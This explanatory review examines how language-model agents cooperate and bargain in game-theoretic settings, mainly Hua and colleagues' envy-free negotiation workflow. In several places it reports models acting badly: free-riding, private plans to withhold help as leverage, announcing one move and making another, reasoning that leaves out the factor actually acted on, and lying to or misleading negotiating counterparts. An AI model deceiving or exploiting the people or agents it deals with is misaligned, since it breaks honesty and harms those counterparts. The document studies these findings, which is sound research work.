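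A model's partners can also change its behaviour. When Li and Shirado had GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds of the public goods game together, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding, and GPT-4o contributed less as the game went on. Groups of four GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 agents. Experiments that pair copies of one model may also make it look more cooperative than it would be with different models. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) tested all 276 possible pairings of 23 models and found that more similar models cooperated more.

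### Tests on newer models

Recent reasoning models often adjust how much they cooperate depending on their partners. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 averaged a cooperation score of 91.2 with generous partners and 17.7 with extortionate ones.

Reasoning models also differ greatly in how cooperative they are. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studied tasks in which models lose nothing by helping others. Explicit plans to withhold help or use it as leverage appeared in 39.3% of o3's private thoughts, but in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) also reports that cooperation varies by provider and by model generation.

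The same steps can produce opposite behaviour. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents plan privately, announce a move publicly and then act. One of their games was the Diner's Dilemma, in which five people split a restaurant bill equally and each is tempted to order an expensive meal. The equilibrium is for everyone to order the expensive meal, which gives each person a payoff of 2, compared with 3 if everyone orders the cheap one.

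Over ten rounds, groups of GPT-5.2 copies settled on the expensive meal and earned 2.00 on average, while groups of Llama-4-Maverick copies nearly always chose the cheap one and earned 2.99. Agents of both models ordered a different meal from the one they had announced more than 96% of the time, but the Llama agents did so by announcing the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one. Shi and colleagues used the same three stages throughout, so we can't tell from their results how either model would have behaved without them.

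### Calculation, goal or cue?

One explanation for these effects is that the steps make models do a calculation they otherwise leave out. This fits GPT-4's failure to use its own predictions in the Battle of the Sexes and GPT-4o's larger catch once it knew the sustainable amount. Piatti and colleagues also tested the models separately on the skills that GovSim requires. The ability to work out the sustainable catch using beliefs about what the other agents would do accounted for 82% of the variation between models in how long their fisheries lasted. This is only a correlation, and stronger models may have had other advantages.

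Missing calculations explain less of the newest models' behavior. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) separates whether a model understands the payoffs from whether it acts on them. In one experiment, an agent can either earn 0.35 points by answering its own question or give up k points to reveal a danger to another agent. Scripted partners ensure that the team always succeeds if the agent helps. Success is worth 1 point in total, and the helper gets a share α of it.

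Helping therefore benefits the helper if α − k > 0.35. If helping deducts k = 0.10 from the helper's payoff, the helper needs more than 45% of the team's point to benefit. With a smaller share, helping is still good for the team but leaves the helper worse off.

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 all correctly identified which option paid them more every time. But when helping would leave them worse off, Fable still helped in 97.9% of cases and Opus in 46.3%. Sol never helped when its share was just below the break-even point and always helped when it was just above. The models made the same calculation but acted differently, so they must have weighted their own payoff differently. But in a version without scripted partners, Fable helped only 5.6% of the time when the cost was 0.15.

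This supports a second explanation, that reasoning steps can change the goal a model pursues. "Ensure self-interest" in Li and Shirado's example looks like such a change. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also found that models whose cooperation grew gave cooperative reasons much more often than models whose cooperation collapsed. The latter more often mentioned free-riding and Nash equilibria.

But a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) describes a case in which GLM 5.3 treated one counterparty noticeably differently without clearly mentioning the relevant fact about that counterparty in its chain of thought. A more direct test would keep the calculation steps the same and change only the final instruction, from "choose what earns you the most" to "choose what earns the group the most".

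A third explanation is that the wording evokes a social norm. Curvo and colleagues kept the mathematics of the fishing game but rewrote it as a shared house where the agents had to remove rubbish. Without any universalisation sentence, GPT-4o-mini survived all 12 months instead of one, and so did Llama-2-13B. The agents also discussed taking turns, which they never did when fishing. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to take turns from how people share household chores.

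Other framing changes have had similar effects. In *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, GPT-4 cooperated in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma described as a situation between friends, reasoning that it would have no later chance to repair the friendship. *SODE* (2026) reports that a long-term framing restored reciprocity in reasoning models.

Wording does not always matter, however. Akata and colleagues changed the names of the options, their order, the currency and the cover story, and GPT-4 still failed to alternate in the Battle of the Sexes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it still almost always refused to cooperate again after the other player defected. But when they told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it started cooperating again. That hint may have worked because it gave GPT-4 a reason to expect future cooperation, rather than because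 it sounded friendly.

The universalisation sentence combines a useful number with a familiar moral idea, and either could explain its effect. GPT-4o's larger catch suggests that the number mattered for that model. For GPT-4o-mini, the rubbish experiment shows that changing the story can affect survival just as much without giving the number. Comparing the full sentence with a bare statement of the sustainable catch would help separate the two explanations.

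## How does a workflow bargain when preferences are hidden?

When players can't see each other's preferences, Hua and colleagues' workflow has each agent guess what the other values, then choose the best offer for itself among those the other might consider fair. If the other refuses, the agent revises its guess. When both sides used the workflow, their joint scores came close to the maximum. For two of the three models, most of the gain probably came from reaching more deals rather than better ones. The experiments don't show which part of the workflow was responsible.

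### The game

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) introduced the game that Hua and colleagues used. Two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player knows what each type of item is worth to them, but not what it is worth to the other player. The whole pile is worth 10 points to each player. The players exchange messages in ordinary language until one of them declares a deal, and then each records what they think they agreed on. If their records differ, or if they give up, both get 0.

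Every item is worth something to at least one player, and some are worth something to both. The players therefore can't both score 10, but they can often gain by trading items they care less about.

Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 negotiations between people, of which 80.1% ended in a deal, and trained small neural networks on these dialogues. A network trained only to imitate people earned 6.2 points per deal against human opponents. A version trained to score points, which also planned ahead by simulating the rest of the conversation, earned 8.0 points per deal. But it held out for more and reached a deal only 57% of the time, compared with 76.5% for the imitator, so its average over all negotiations was slightly lower (4.6 points against 4.7).

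### Guess, offer, revise

Hua and colleagues assume that each player wants first to reach a deal, and then to earn as much as possible from it. They also assume that players will agree only to an envy-free division. Their reason is that people often reject offers they find unfair, even when accepting would leave them better off.

In this game, a division is envy-free if both players get at least 5 points by their own values. Each player's values add up to 10, so a player who gets at least 5 points can't prefer the other's share.

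From Alice's side, the workflow is a loop:

1. Alice holds beliefs about what Bob's values might be. At the start, she treats every possibility as equally likely.
2. She looks for the division that earns her the most, among those that could be envy-free given her beliefs.
3. She proposes it. Bob accepts, or he rejects it and can make a counteroffer.
4. If Bob rejects it, she updates her beliefs and returns to step 2.

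Step 2 can be written as an optimisation problem:

Choose L to maximise U<sub>A</sub>(L<sub>A</sub>), subject to P<sub>EF</sub>(L) > 0.

Here L is a division of the items, L<sub>A</sub> is Alice's share, and U<sub>A</sub>(L<sub>A</sub>) is what that share is worth to her. P<sub>EF</sub>(L) is the probability, according to Alice's beliefs, that the division is envy-free. If v is a possible set of values for Bob and q(v) is the probability Alice assigns to it, then P<sub>EF</sub>(L) is the sum of q(v) over every v for which both players would get at least 5 points. The condition only requires this probability to be above zero, so Alice can make a very ambitious offer as long as she believes there is some chance that Bob would find it fair.

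Step 4 uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence:

q<sub>new</sub>(v) = (1 − λ) q(v) + λ · P(R | v) q(v) / Σ<sub>w</sub> P(R | w) q(w)

R is the event that Bob rejects the offer, and P(R | v) is the probability that he would do so if his values were v. The sum over every possible set of values w makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much Alice learns from the rejection. At 0 she ignores it, and at 1 she applies Bayes' rule in full.

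The formula also needs a theory of why Bob says no. Hua and colleagues allow two reasons:

- If the offer would give Bob less than half by his own values, P(R | v) = 1/(1 + γ).
- If the offer would be fair to Bob but another possibly envy-free division would give him more, P(R | v) = γ/(1 + γ).
- Otherwise Bob has no reason to refuse, and P(R | v) = 0.

The number γ, also between 0 and 1, represents how likely Bob is to turn down a fair offer in the hope of a better one. Since nobody knows its true value, Hua and colleagues set it to 1, which makes both probabilities 1/2.

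A program could carry out step 2 exactly by listing every division and checking each against Bob's possible values. Hua and colleagues instead have the language model judge whether a division is envy-free and whether it best serves the model's own interests. The optimisation formula therefore describes the division the model should look for, but the model can choose the wrong one.

### Dividing a book, a hat and three balls

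Suppose there are one book, one hat and three balls. A book is worth 1 point to Alice, a hat 3 and each ball 2. For Bob, the values are 1, 0 and 3. There are 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 ways to divide the items. Eight of them give Bob the hat, which is a waste because it is worth nothing to him. These are the other eight:

| Alice gets | Bob gets | Alice's points | Bob's points | Envy-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
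| Hat | Book, 3 balls | 3 | 10 | No |
| Book, hat | 3 balls | 4 | 9 | No |
| Hat, 1 ball | Book, 2 balls | 5 | 7 | Yes |
| Book, hat, 1 ball | 2 balls | 6 | 6 | Yes |
| Hat, 2 balls | Book, 1 ball | 7 | 4 | No |
| Book, hat, 2 balls | 1 ball | 8 | 3 | No |
| Hat, 3 balls | Book | 9 | 1 | No |
| Everything | Nothing | 10 | 0 | No |

All eight divisions are Pareto optimal, but only two are envy-free. Both of those give Alice the hat and one ball and give Bob two balls, so the players only have to settle who gets the book. If both knew each other's values, Alice would propose the division that scores 6 for each player, and Bob would propose the one that scores 5 for Alice and 7 for him. The fairness rule lowers the joint score slightly here, from 13 for the first two divisions in the table to 12 for the fair ones.

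But Alice doesn't know Bob's values. If they are whole numbers, there are 26 possibilities, and in nine of them Bob values the book at 5 or more. Alice's best offer under the workflow is therefore to keep the hat and all the balls, which earns her 9 points, and give Bob the book. The book is actually worth 1 point to Bob, so he refuses.

Alice now updates her beliefs, but the rejection rules out only the possibility that Bob values the book at 10 and everything else at 0, since the book alone would then have given him all he could want. The other 25 possibilities remain equally likely even if λ is 1, because when γ is 1, Bob is as likely to reject the offer if he is holding out for more as if he finds it unfair. In eight of the 25, Bob values the book at 5 or more, so the same offer still passes the test and earns Alice the most. A program that followed the formulas literally would therefore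 repeat it forever.

Setting γ to 0 and λ to 1 would solve this problem, because Alice would then take every rejection as proof that her offer was unfair to Bob. The first refusal would rule out all nine possibilities in which he values the book highly. Alice would next try for 7 points with two offers, the hat alone and the book with one ball. These are worth 0 and 4 to Bob, so he would refuse both. Only six possibilities would then remain, and Alice would have to settle for 6 points by offering Bob either two balls or the book and the hat. The two balls are worth 6 to him, so the players could reach the 6, 6 division on the fourth or fifth offer. But Alice would draw the wrong conclusion if Bob had turned down a fair offer to get a better one.

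A language model can avoid the endless loop without any change to the formulas, because it can take into account that Bob has already said no. It can also use what he says, whereas the update formula uses only the fact that he refused. For example, if Bob replies that he wants the book and two balls, he has revealed that he cares about the balls and perhaps not about the hat.

Hua and colleagues warn that this update, which relies on what Bob says, assumes a rational opponent and is vulnerable to deception. The networks that Lewis and colleagues trained had already learned one such deception, feigning interest in a worthless item and later giving it up as a "compromise".

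### Results when both sides used the workflow

Hua and colleagues tested the workflow on cases where the players wanted similar things, which makes conflict more likely. They measured similarity by adding up the differences between the two players' values for a book, a hat and a ball. In the example above, the total is 0 + 3 + 1 = 4. In the human negotiations, people reached a deal in 54% of cases at the lowest total, 2, and 74% at the highest, 11, which supports using the total as a measure of difficulty.

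From the 50 most difficult cases, Hua and colleagues used the 44 that have an envy-free division. These are the results for matched play:

| Model | Deals, direct | Envy-free deals, direct | Rounds, direct | Joint score, direct | Joint score, workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42 of 44 | 31 | 7.1 | 11.11 | 12.11 |
| GPT-4o | 28 of 44 | 17 | 18.5 | 7.14 | 12.18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 21 of 44 | 12 | 4.4 | 5.70 | 12.31 |

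The best possible average, counting only divisions that are both envy-free and Pareto optimal, is 12.48. With the workflow, all three models came within 0.4 points of it. Opus improved the most, moving from last place to first.

Without the workflow, long conversations did not always end in a deal. GPT-4o negotiated for an average of 18.5 rounds but failed to reach a deal in 16 cases. The reasoning model o1, prompted directly, took 3.9 rounds and reached 33 deals, with a joint score of 8.82. People had reached a deal in 30 of the same cases, with a joint score of 6.64. Hua and colleagues write that all the models did better than people, but directly prompted Opus had a lower joint score and reached fewer deals than people did.

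The scores also show roughly how many deals the models reached with the workflow. A failed negotiation scores 0, while an envy-free deal is worth at least 10 points to the two players together, so each failure lowers the average over 44 cases by at least 0.23 points. Opus fell 0.17 points short of the best possible average, GPT-4o 0.30 and Sonnet 0.37. Unless some unfair deals scored higher than the best fair ones, Opus must have reached a deal every time, and GPT-4o and Sonnet can each have failed at most once.

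The improvements for GPT-4o and Opus are too large to be explained by chance or small details of the set-up. Sonnet's one-point gain is less certain, because a setting unrelated to the workflow changed GPT-4o's score by almost as much. That setting was temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. When Hua and colleagues lowered it from 1 to 0 for directly prompted GPT-4o, the joint score fell from 7.14 to 6.44.

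The choice of cases also favours the workflow. All 44 have an envy-free division, so the workflow's assumption that players can find one always held. In the earlier example, where both players prefer the book to the hat, an agent that insisted on an envy-free division would end up with nothing, although both players would be better off splitting the items than making no deal. The six difficult cases that Hua and colleagues left out would have tested how the workflow handles this situation.

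### More deals or better deals?

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERMS-Bench*, separate two ways in which a negotiator can improve. When failure pays nothing, a negotiator's average payoff is

(probability of a deal) × (average payoff when there is a deal).

We can also divide each directly prompted model's joint score by its deal rate, which gives 11.6 points per deal for Sonnet, 11.2 for GPT-4o and 11.9 for Opus. The deals these models reached were quite good, and the models' main problem was that they often failed to reach one.

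Without the workflow, GPT-4o's joint score would have risen from 7.14 to 11.22 if it had closed every negotiation with a deal of its usual quality. That increase is about four fifths of the improvement it made with the workflow. The same calculation gives 94% for Opus, but at most about half for Sonnet, because only two of Sonnet's negotiations had failed.

These shares are only estimates. The negotiations that failed may have been the harder ones, where deals of the usual quality were not available. If so, the workflow would deserve more credit for the quality of the deals.

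Hua and colleagues' results give little support to the idea that the workflow produces more deals by helping agents infer what the other side wants and so make offers it will accept. When they compared the values the agents inferred with the true ones, Opus was the least accurate of the three models but had the highest joint score. With only three models, this doesn't rule out a benefit from inference, but it suggests that accuracy isn't the main cause.

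The example with the balls suggests why accuracy might matter so little. Suppose Alice wrongly concludes that Bob values the hat at 1 and the book at 0. Her best offer that he would find fair is still two balls, the same as if she knew his real values. With only a few items to divide, a rough idea of what Bob wants most is often enough.

### Evidence from other negotiations

*Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of inferring preferences while keeping the model the same. Six GPT-4.1 agents negotiated over the construction of a sports facility. The five open issues allowed 720 possible deals, only three of which were acceptable to all six parties. The researchers ran each method 500 times.

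In one method, the model simply wrote down its estimate of the other parties' scores. In two others, code kept a list of possible preferences for each party and updated their probabilities with Bayes' rule. One of these used only the deals that each party proposed. The other also had the model turn messages into structured evidence, such as "this party considers this issue important". The table shows what happened when all six agents used the same method:

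| Method | All six parties satisfied | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| No prescribed estimation | 37% | – |
| Model estimates scores directly | 32% | 163 |
| Bayes' rule, proposals only | 56% | 189 |
| Bayes' rule, proposals and messages | 62% | 159 |

(The error is the mean squared difference between the true scores and those estimated by the agent leading the negotiation.)

The direct estimates were almost as accurate as the best method's, but they led to full agreement only half as often. Using Bayes' rule on proposals alone gave the least accurate estimates, yet it led to full agreement much more often than direct estimation did. So average accuracy can't explain the differences in agreement. Konishi and colleagues suggest that their combined method did well because its accuracy was more even across the other parties. But the version that used only proposals had the least even accuracy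 and still came second.

The code may have helped by keeping the agents' beliefs consistent from one round to the next. Even without prescribed estimation, agents found at least one valid deal in 97% of negotiations, but only 76% ended with a deal that satisfied the required minimum of five parties. An agent that keeps revising its beliefs about what others want could easily pass up a good proposal.

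In other settings, updating beliefs made hardly any difference, or knowing the other side's preferences did not help. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) describes an agent for a collection of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games. Replacing the agent's updated beliefs about the opponent with fixed ones changed its negotiation score against a tit-for-tat opponent by about 0.011, which is tiny compared with the standard deviation of more than 0.5 in that game's scores.

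In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave agents information about the other side's preferences. The agents described those preferences accurately early in their reasoning, but this did not reliably improve their results. They often gave the other side what it wanted without asking for something they valued in return, and making them state such trades explicitly did not produce more efficient agreements. Opening offers strongly influenced the final deal.

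### A shared idea of fairness

The fairness rule is the other main candidate. In matched play, both agents looked for an envy-free division. This requirement cuts the eight efficient divisions in the example to two and leaves the players arguing over one book. Without the rule, Alice could hold out for 9 points while Bob held out for 10, and each could regard the other as unreasonable.

A rule can help in this way if both players follow it, even when neither infers the other's values well. In GovSim, the sentence about overfishing similarly gave every agent the same standard for a reasonable catch, and results improved. This would also explain why Opus gained so much. When prompted directly, Opus negotiated for an average of only 4.4 rounds and reached no deal in more than half of its cases, but its deals were worth more than those of the other two models. The rule may have helped Opus mainly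 by giving it a reason to accept a deal, rather than by helping it find a good one.

This explanation fits the results, but no experiment has tested it directly. The workflow also included an instruction that reaching a deal was the agents' first objective, which could have raised the deal rate by itself. The agents may also have done better because they wrote more before each message.

If the gain depends on a shared standard, an agent can't count on it against an opponent that wasn't given the workflow, which is the case mixed play tests.

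### How to find out which part worked

Hua and colleagues' published comparisons treat the workflow as a whole, so they don't show how much each step contributes. Their published code lets a user switch the workflow on for Alice, Bob, both or neither, but it lists no option to switch off a single step.

A useful ablation would vary inference and fairness separately:

| Version | Prescribed inference | Fairness rule |
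|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | No | No |
| Rule only | No | Yes |
| Inference only | Yes | No |
| Full workflow | Yes | Yes |

The rule-only agents might receive one extra sentence, telling them to propose and accept only divisions that give each player at least half by that player's own values. If they did as well as the agents with the full workflow, the belief updates would be unnecessary. Following the rule does take some idea of Bob's values, since an agent must judge what would be fair to him, but the rule-only agents could form this idea informally or ask him.

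All four versions should give the model the same first objective and the same amount of text to write. The experimenters should report the deal rate separately from the points per deal, and they should include cases with no envy-free division. An agent with the fairness rule might do worse than direct prompting in those cases, which would show how much of its success depends on which cases are tested.

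A further test could give Alice Bob's real values. If her results barely improved, her guesses were not what was holding her back. Zhang and colleagues use a more detailed version of this test in price negotiations. They run the same agent under three conditions. In the first, it has to infer the other side's hidden characteristics, such as its price limit and its urgency. In the second, it receives the exact probabilities that a perfect reasoner would calculate from the evidence so far. In the third, it receives the true characteristics. They then compare the results with those of a reference strategy, which a program calculates to be the best possible against this opponent:

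U<sub>best</sub> − U<sub>infer</sub> = (U<sub>prob</sub> − U<sub>infer</sub>) + (U<sub>true</sub> − U<sub>prob</sub>) + (U<sub>best</sub> − U<sub>true</sub>)

Each U is an average payoff. The first bracket measures the payoff the agent loses through poor inference, the second measures the loss from uncertainty that even a perfect reasoner would have, and the third measures the loss from failing to act well on the information it has. The agents that Cosentino and colleagues studied seem to have had mainly the third problem.

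The exact probabilities are available only because Zhang and colleagues' agents negotiate against a program whose behaviour is fully known. If Bob is another language model, nobody can calculate what a perfect reasoner would conclude from his messages. But an experimenter could still tell Alice Bob's true values and compare her results with and without that knowledge.

Newer models would also change what such an experiment could find. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate supply contracts in which the buyer had private information about demand. The prompts explained the payoffs but did not tell the agents what to offer or how to update their beliefs. The agents reached a deal in 98.9% of 9,840 negotiations, so a workflow could hardly have raised the deal rate. There was more room to improve speed, because the agents took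 an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25.

A high deal rate can also hide bad deals. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. Deal or No Deal can't test for this mistake, because no deal in it is worth less than walking away.

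## What happens when only one side uses the workflow?

When only one side used Hua and colleagues' bargaining workflow, that side always earned less than its opponent. In four of six comparisons it still earned more than it would have without the workflow, mainly because it reached more deals. Whether an agent should adopt the workflow therefore depends on the model, the agent's role and what the opponent does. A misprint in the published results also affects the answer for one of the three models.

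### Scores in mixed play

Hua and colleagues used the same 44 difficult cases for mixed play as for matched play. Each model played against a copy of itself, once with the workflow only for Alice and once with it only for Bob. The last column of the table shows what the same agent earned in the same role when neither side used the workflow:

| Model | Who used the workflow | Its score | Opponent's score | Its score if neither used it |
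|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Alice | 4.88 | 6.57 | 5.55 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Bob | 5.70 | 6.39 | 5.57 |
| GPT-4o | Alice | 3.66 | 6.18 | 2.80 |
| GPT-4o | Bob | 4.14 | 5.75 | 4.38 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Alice | 5.09 | 5.53 | 2.68 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Bob | 4.57 | 4.86 | 3.02 |

The agent with the workflow scored lower than its opponent in every row, and GPT-4o as Alice trailed by the most, 2.52 points. Much of that gap comes from the role, because Bob also outscored Alice in all the matched games. When neither GPT-4o agent used the workflow, Alice already trailed by 1.58 points. Giving Bob the workflow made more difference, moving him from 1.58 points ahead to 1.61 behind.

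Averaging over the two roles removes this bias. On that average, the agent with the workflow scored about 2.1 points lower than its opponent for GPT-4o, 1.2 for Sonnet and 0.4 for Opus.

The workflow looks better when we compare each agent's score with the last column. GPT-4o as Alice earned far less than Bob, but its score still rose from 2.80 without the workflow to 3.66 with it. Opus gained 2.41 points as Alice and 1.55 as Bob. Only Sonnet as Alice (5.55 to 4.88) and GPT-4o as Bob (4.38 to 4.14) scored lower with the workflow.

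When one agent adopted the workflow against a directly prompted opponent, the opponent gained more. Averaged over roles, a GPT-4o agent gained 0.3 points and its opponent gained 2.4. An Opus agent gained 2.0 and its opponent 2.3, while a Sonnet agent lost 0.3 and its opponent gained 0.9. The two agents' combined score rose in all three cases, but the adopting agent's own result may not justify the extra prompts.

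Hua and colleagues describe the agent with the workflow as exploited because it earned less than its opponent. But whether an agent is exploitable depends on whether its opponent can gain by changing its method. Against a Sonnet agent with the workflow, an opponent gained 0.46 points as Alice or 0.41 as Bob by using direct prompting instead of the workflow. Against GPT-4o, the same change lowered the opponent's score by 0.18 points as Alice and 0.07 as Bob, and against Opus it lowered the score by nearly a full point in either role. So direct prompting exploited the workflow only when the model was Sonnet. A method designed to exploit the workflow might have succeeded against all three models.

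In their abstract, Hua and colleagues credit the workflow with "reducing susceptibility to exploitation during negotiations". That claim is hard to reconcile with the mixed-play results, and in discussing those results they themselves warn that opponents without the workflow can exploit an agent that uses it.

### More deals on worse terms

The difference between the models becomes easier to understand after separating the number of deals from what the agent earned in each one. This table compares the agent with the workflow in mixed play with the same agent when neither side used it. The points per deal are the average score divided by the share of cases that ended in a deal:

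| Agent | Deals without workflow | Deals with workflow | Points per deal without | Points per deal with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet as Alice | 42 | 43 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| Sonnet as Bob | 42 | 44 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o as Alice | 28 | 36 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o as Bob | 28 | 36 | 6.9 | 5.1 |
| Opus as Alice | 21 | 40 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Opus as Bob | 21 | 35 | 6.3 | 5.7 |

The workflow rarely got an agent a better deal. GPT-4o as Alice earned slightly more per deal, Opus as Alice earned about the same, and the other four agents earned less. But every agent reached more deals, and Opus as Alice reached nearly twice as many. GPT-4o's negotiations also fell from 18.5 rounds to about 11 or 12, even though only one side followed the workflow.

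Adopting the workflow therefore helps an agent if the extra deals are worth more than the points it gives up in each deal. Sonnet already reached 42 of 44 deals, so even a perfect deal rate could not make up for a drop of more than about 4.5% in points per deal. As Alice, its points per deal fell by 14%, so it scored lower overall. As Bob, they fell by only 2%, and it came out slightly ahead.

Hua and colleagues suggest another explanation for Sonnet's loss, that the workflow made a skilled negotiator easier to exploit. The deal counts can be explained without this. GPT-4o as Bob gave up more per deal than Sonnet did in either role, but eight additional deals made up for most of what it gave up. Some of the additional deals probably came from harder cases, where a good share was difficult to get, so the table may exaggerate how much the agents conceded.

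If this account is right, newer models should resemble Sonnet more than Opus. The models in Liang and Xu's supply negotiations almost always reached a deal without a workflow, so a workflow could add few deals to make up for any concessions.

### Fairness that only one side observes

Hua and colleagues attribute the relative losses to the fairness rule. The agent with the workflow looks for divisions that are envy-free for both sides, while its opponent can ask for any division.

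The earlier example with one book, one hat and three balls shows how this can make a player lose points. Alice values the book at 1 point, the hat at 3 and each ball at 2, while Bob values them at 1, 0 and 3. The two efficient envy-free divisions differ only in who gets the book. Both players score 6 if Alice gets it, but if Bob gets it, she scores 5 and he scores 7.

Suppose only Alice uses the workflow, and she has worked out Bob's values. She proposes the division that gives each of them 6 points. Bob refuses and says he needs the book too. Alice still gets 5 of her 10 points under his proposal, so it passes her fairness test, and her workflow puts reaching a deal ahead of earning more, so she concedes the book. Bob gains a point by refusing an offer that was already fair, and Alice loses one.

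If Bob refuses, the talks might fail and leave him with nothing. If Alice would otherwise concede, refusing earns him 7(1 − q) points on average, where q is the probability of failure. This is more than the 6 points he could take immediately as long as q is below 1/7. Refusing is therefore probably worthwhile against an agent whose instructions make a deal the first objective.

A Bob with the workflow might also argue over the book, since he is following instructions to look for the fair division that is best for him, but he would stop at 7 points. A directly prompted Bob could open by demanding the book and all three balls, which would give him 10 points and leave Alice with 3. If Alice opens at 6 points and they meet roughly halfway, she gets 4 or 5. If she had opened by asking for the hat and all three balls, worth 9 to her, meeting halfway would have given her 6.

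Knowing Bob's values can even hurt Alice here. While she is unsure of them, the workflow allows her to ask for 9 points, because Bob might value the book highly enough to find that fair. Once she knows them, she can ask for at most 6. Bob's demands have no such limit, however much he knows about her.

The fairness rule ought to protect Alice as well, because a division that gives her less than 5 points is not envy-free. If she held to that minimum, Bob could get at most 7 points in this example. But GPT-4o averaged less than 4.5 points per deal as Alice, so it must have accepted some deals worth less than 5. Only 16 of its 36 deals were envy-free, compared with 17 of 28 when neither side used the workflow. Sonnet also averaged slightly under 5 points as Alice.

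So the rule seems to have limited what the agents asked for without stopping them from accepting less than half. This is perhaps unsurprising, because the workflow puts reaching a deal first and relies on a language model, rather than code, to apply the fairness test. A strict minimum would have prevented the worst deals, but some of those negotiations would then have ended with no deal. Hua and colleagues mention that the agent may either accept a poor division or reject an unfair offer, in which case the talks may stall.

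### Beliefs that assume an honest opponent

Bob can also gain by misleading Alice about what he wants. Under the workflow, she chooses offers based on her beliefs about his values, and she forms those beliefs by assuming he is honest and rational.

Suppose Bob says, "Everything is worth 2 to me." This is plausible because five items at 2 points each add up to 10, but the balls are actually worth 3 each to him and the hat is worth nothing. If Alice believes him, she thinks that two balls, or the book and the hat, are worth only 4 to him, so offering either pair would seem unfair. To give Bob at least 5 points by his claimed values while keeping 5 for herself, she has to offer the book and two balls. She believes this gives him 6 points, but it gives him 7.

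Bob has earned the same extra point as in the previous example, this time without Alice conceding anything. She thinks she is making the best fair offer available. Checking whether her offers followed the workflow would not reveal the error, because it is in the beliefs she put into the workflow.

Bob doesn't have to say anything false, either. Suppose Alice treats every refusal as proof that her offer was unfair to him, which is one setting of the workflow's update formula. She has already tried the offers that would leave her with 7 points or more, and Bob has honestly refused them. She now offers him two balls, and he refuses those as well, although they are worth 6 to him. The rest follows from that one misleading refusal:

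1. Alice rules out every set of values in which two balls would be worth at least 5 to Bob. This includes his real values.
2. She looks for another division that would leave her with 6 points and offers him the book and the hat. These are worth 1 to him, so he refuses.
3. The only fair divisions she still considers possible leave her with 5 points. She offers either the hat and a ball, which Bob refuses, or the book and two balls, which he accepts for 7 points.

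Hua and colleagues chose a different setting, under which Alice learns much less from a refusal. That makes this trick harder, but she also learns less from honest refusals, because the formula can't distinguish them from misleading ones.

It is not clear how much either kind of deception contributed to the mixed-play results. Hua and colleagues mention only fairness when explaining those results, and they do not count how often the directly prompted agents misled their opponents. But models do not need special instructions to attempt deception. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, found that off-the-shelf models tried to lie about their private information when bargaining.

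An agent that updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule is not necessarily easy to exploit. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* compared 216 people, several language models and custom Bayesian agents in the same trading games. The Bayesian agents earned the most, using their beliefs to ask for more. They made aggressive proposals that the other players often rejected, while the language models tended to make conservative ones. In Hua and colleagues' workflow, beliefs also limit what the agent may ask for, which gives the opponent a reason to manipulate those beliefs.

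### The adoption game

If a workflow helps when both sides use it but may hurt a side that uses it alone, choosing whether to use it is a strategic problem. Hua and colleagues model this as an adoption game. Before the negotiation, Alice's owner and Bob's owner each choose the workflow or direct prompting. Each owner's payoff is the average score their agent's method earned against the other agent's method.

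The results for Sonnet give this table, with Alice's score first in each cell:

| | Bob uses the workflow | Bob uses direct prompting |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice uses the workflow** | 5.93, 6.16 | 4.88, 6.57 |
| **Alice uses direct prompting** | 6.39, 5.70 | 5.55, 5.57 |

Alice does better with direct prompting whatever Bob does (6.39 against 5.93, and 5.55 against 4.88). Bob does better without the workflow if Alice uses it (6.57 against 6.16), but slightly better with it if she doesn't (5.70 against 5.57). The only equilibrium is therefore the bottom-left cell, in which only Bob uses the workflow.

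Hua and colleagues instead reported a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which neither side uses the workflow although both would be better off if they did. That result depends on an incorrect score. Their summary of the adoption game gives Bob's score in the bottom-left cell as 5.07, but their results table for that experiment gives it as 5.70. The correct score must be 5.70, because the same row of the table gives a total of 12.09, and 6.39 + 5.70 = 12.09. Someone probably swapped the digits when copying the table. The 5.07 creates the dilemma because it makes Bob better off dropping the workflow too.

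The misprint is in the revised version that Hua and colleagues posted on 12 November 2024, four days after the first. They do not seem to have posted a later version.

In the corrected equilibrium, only Bob uses the workflow, and the outcome is much better than in the published one. The two Sonnet agents earn 12.09 points between them, practically the same as when both use it. Alice takes a larger share, which Bob's owner has some reason to resent. But this is not a dilemma in the usual sense, because no other combination of choices would make both players better off.

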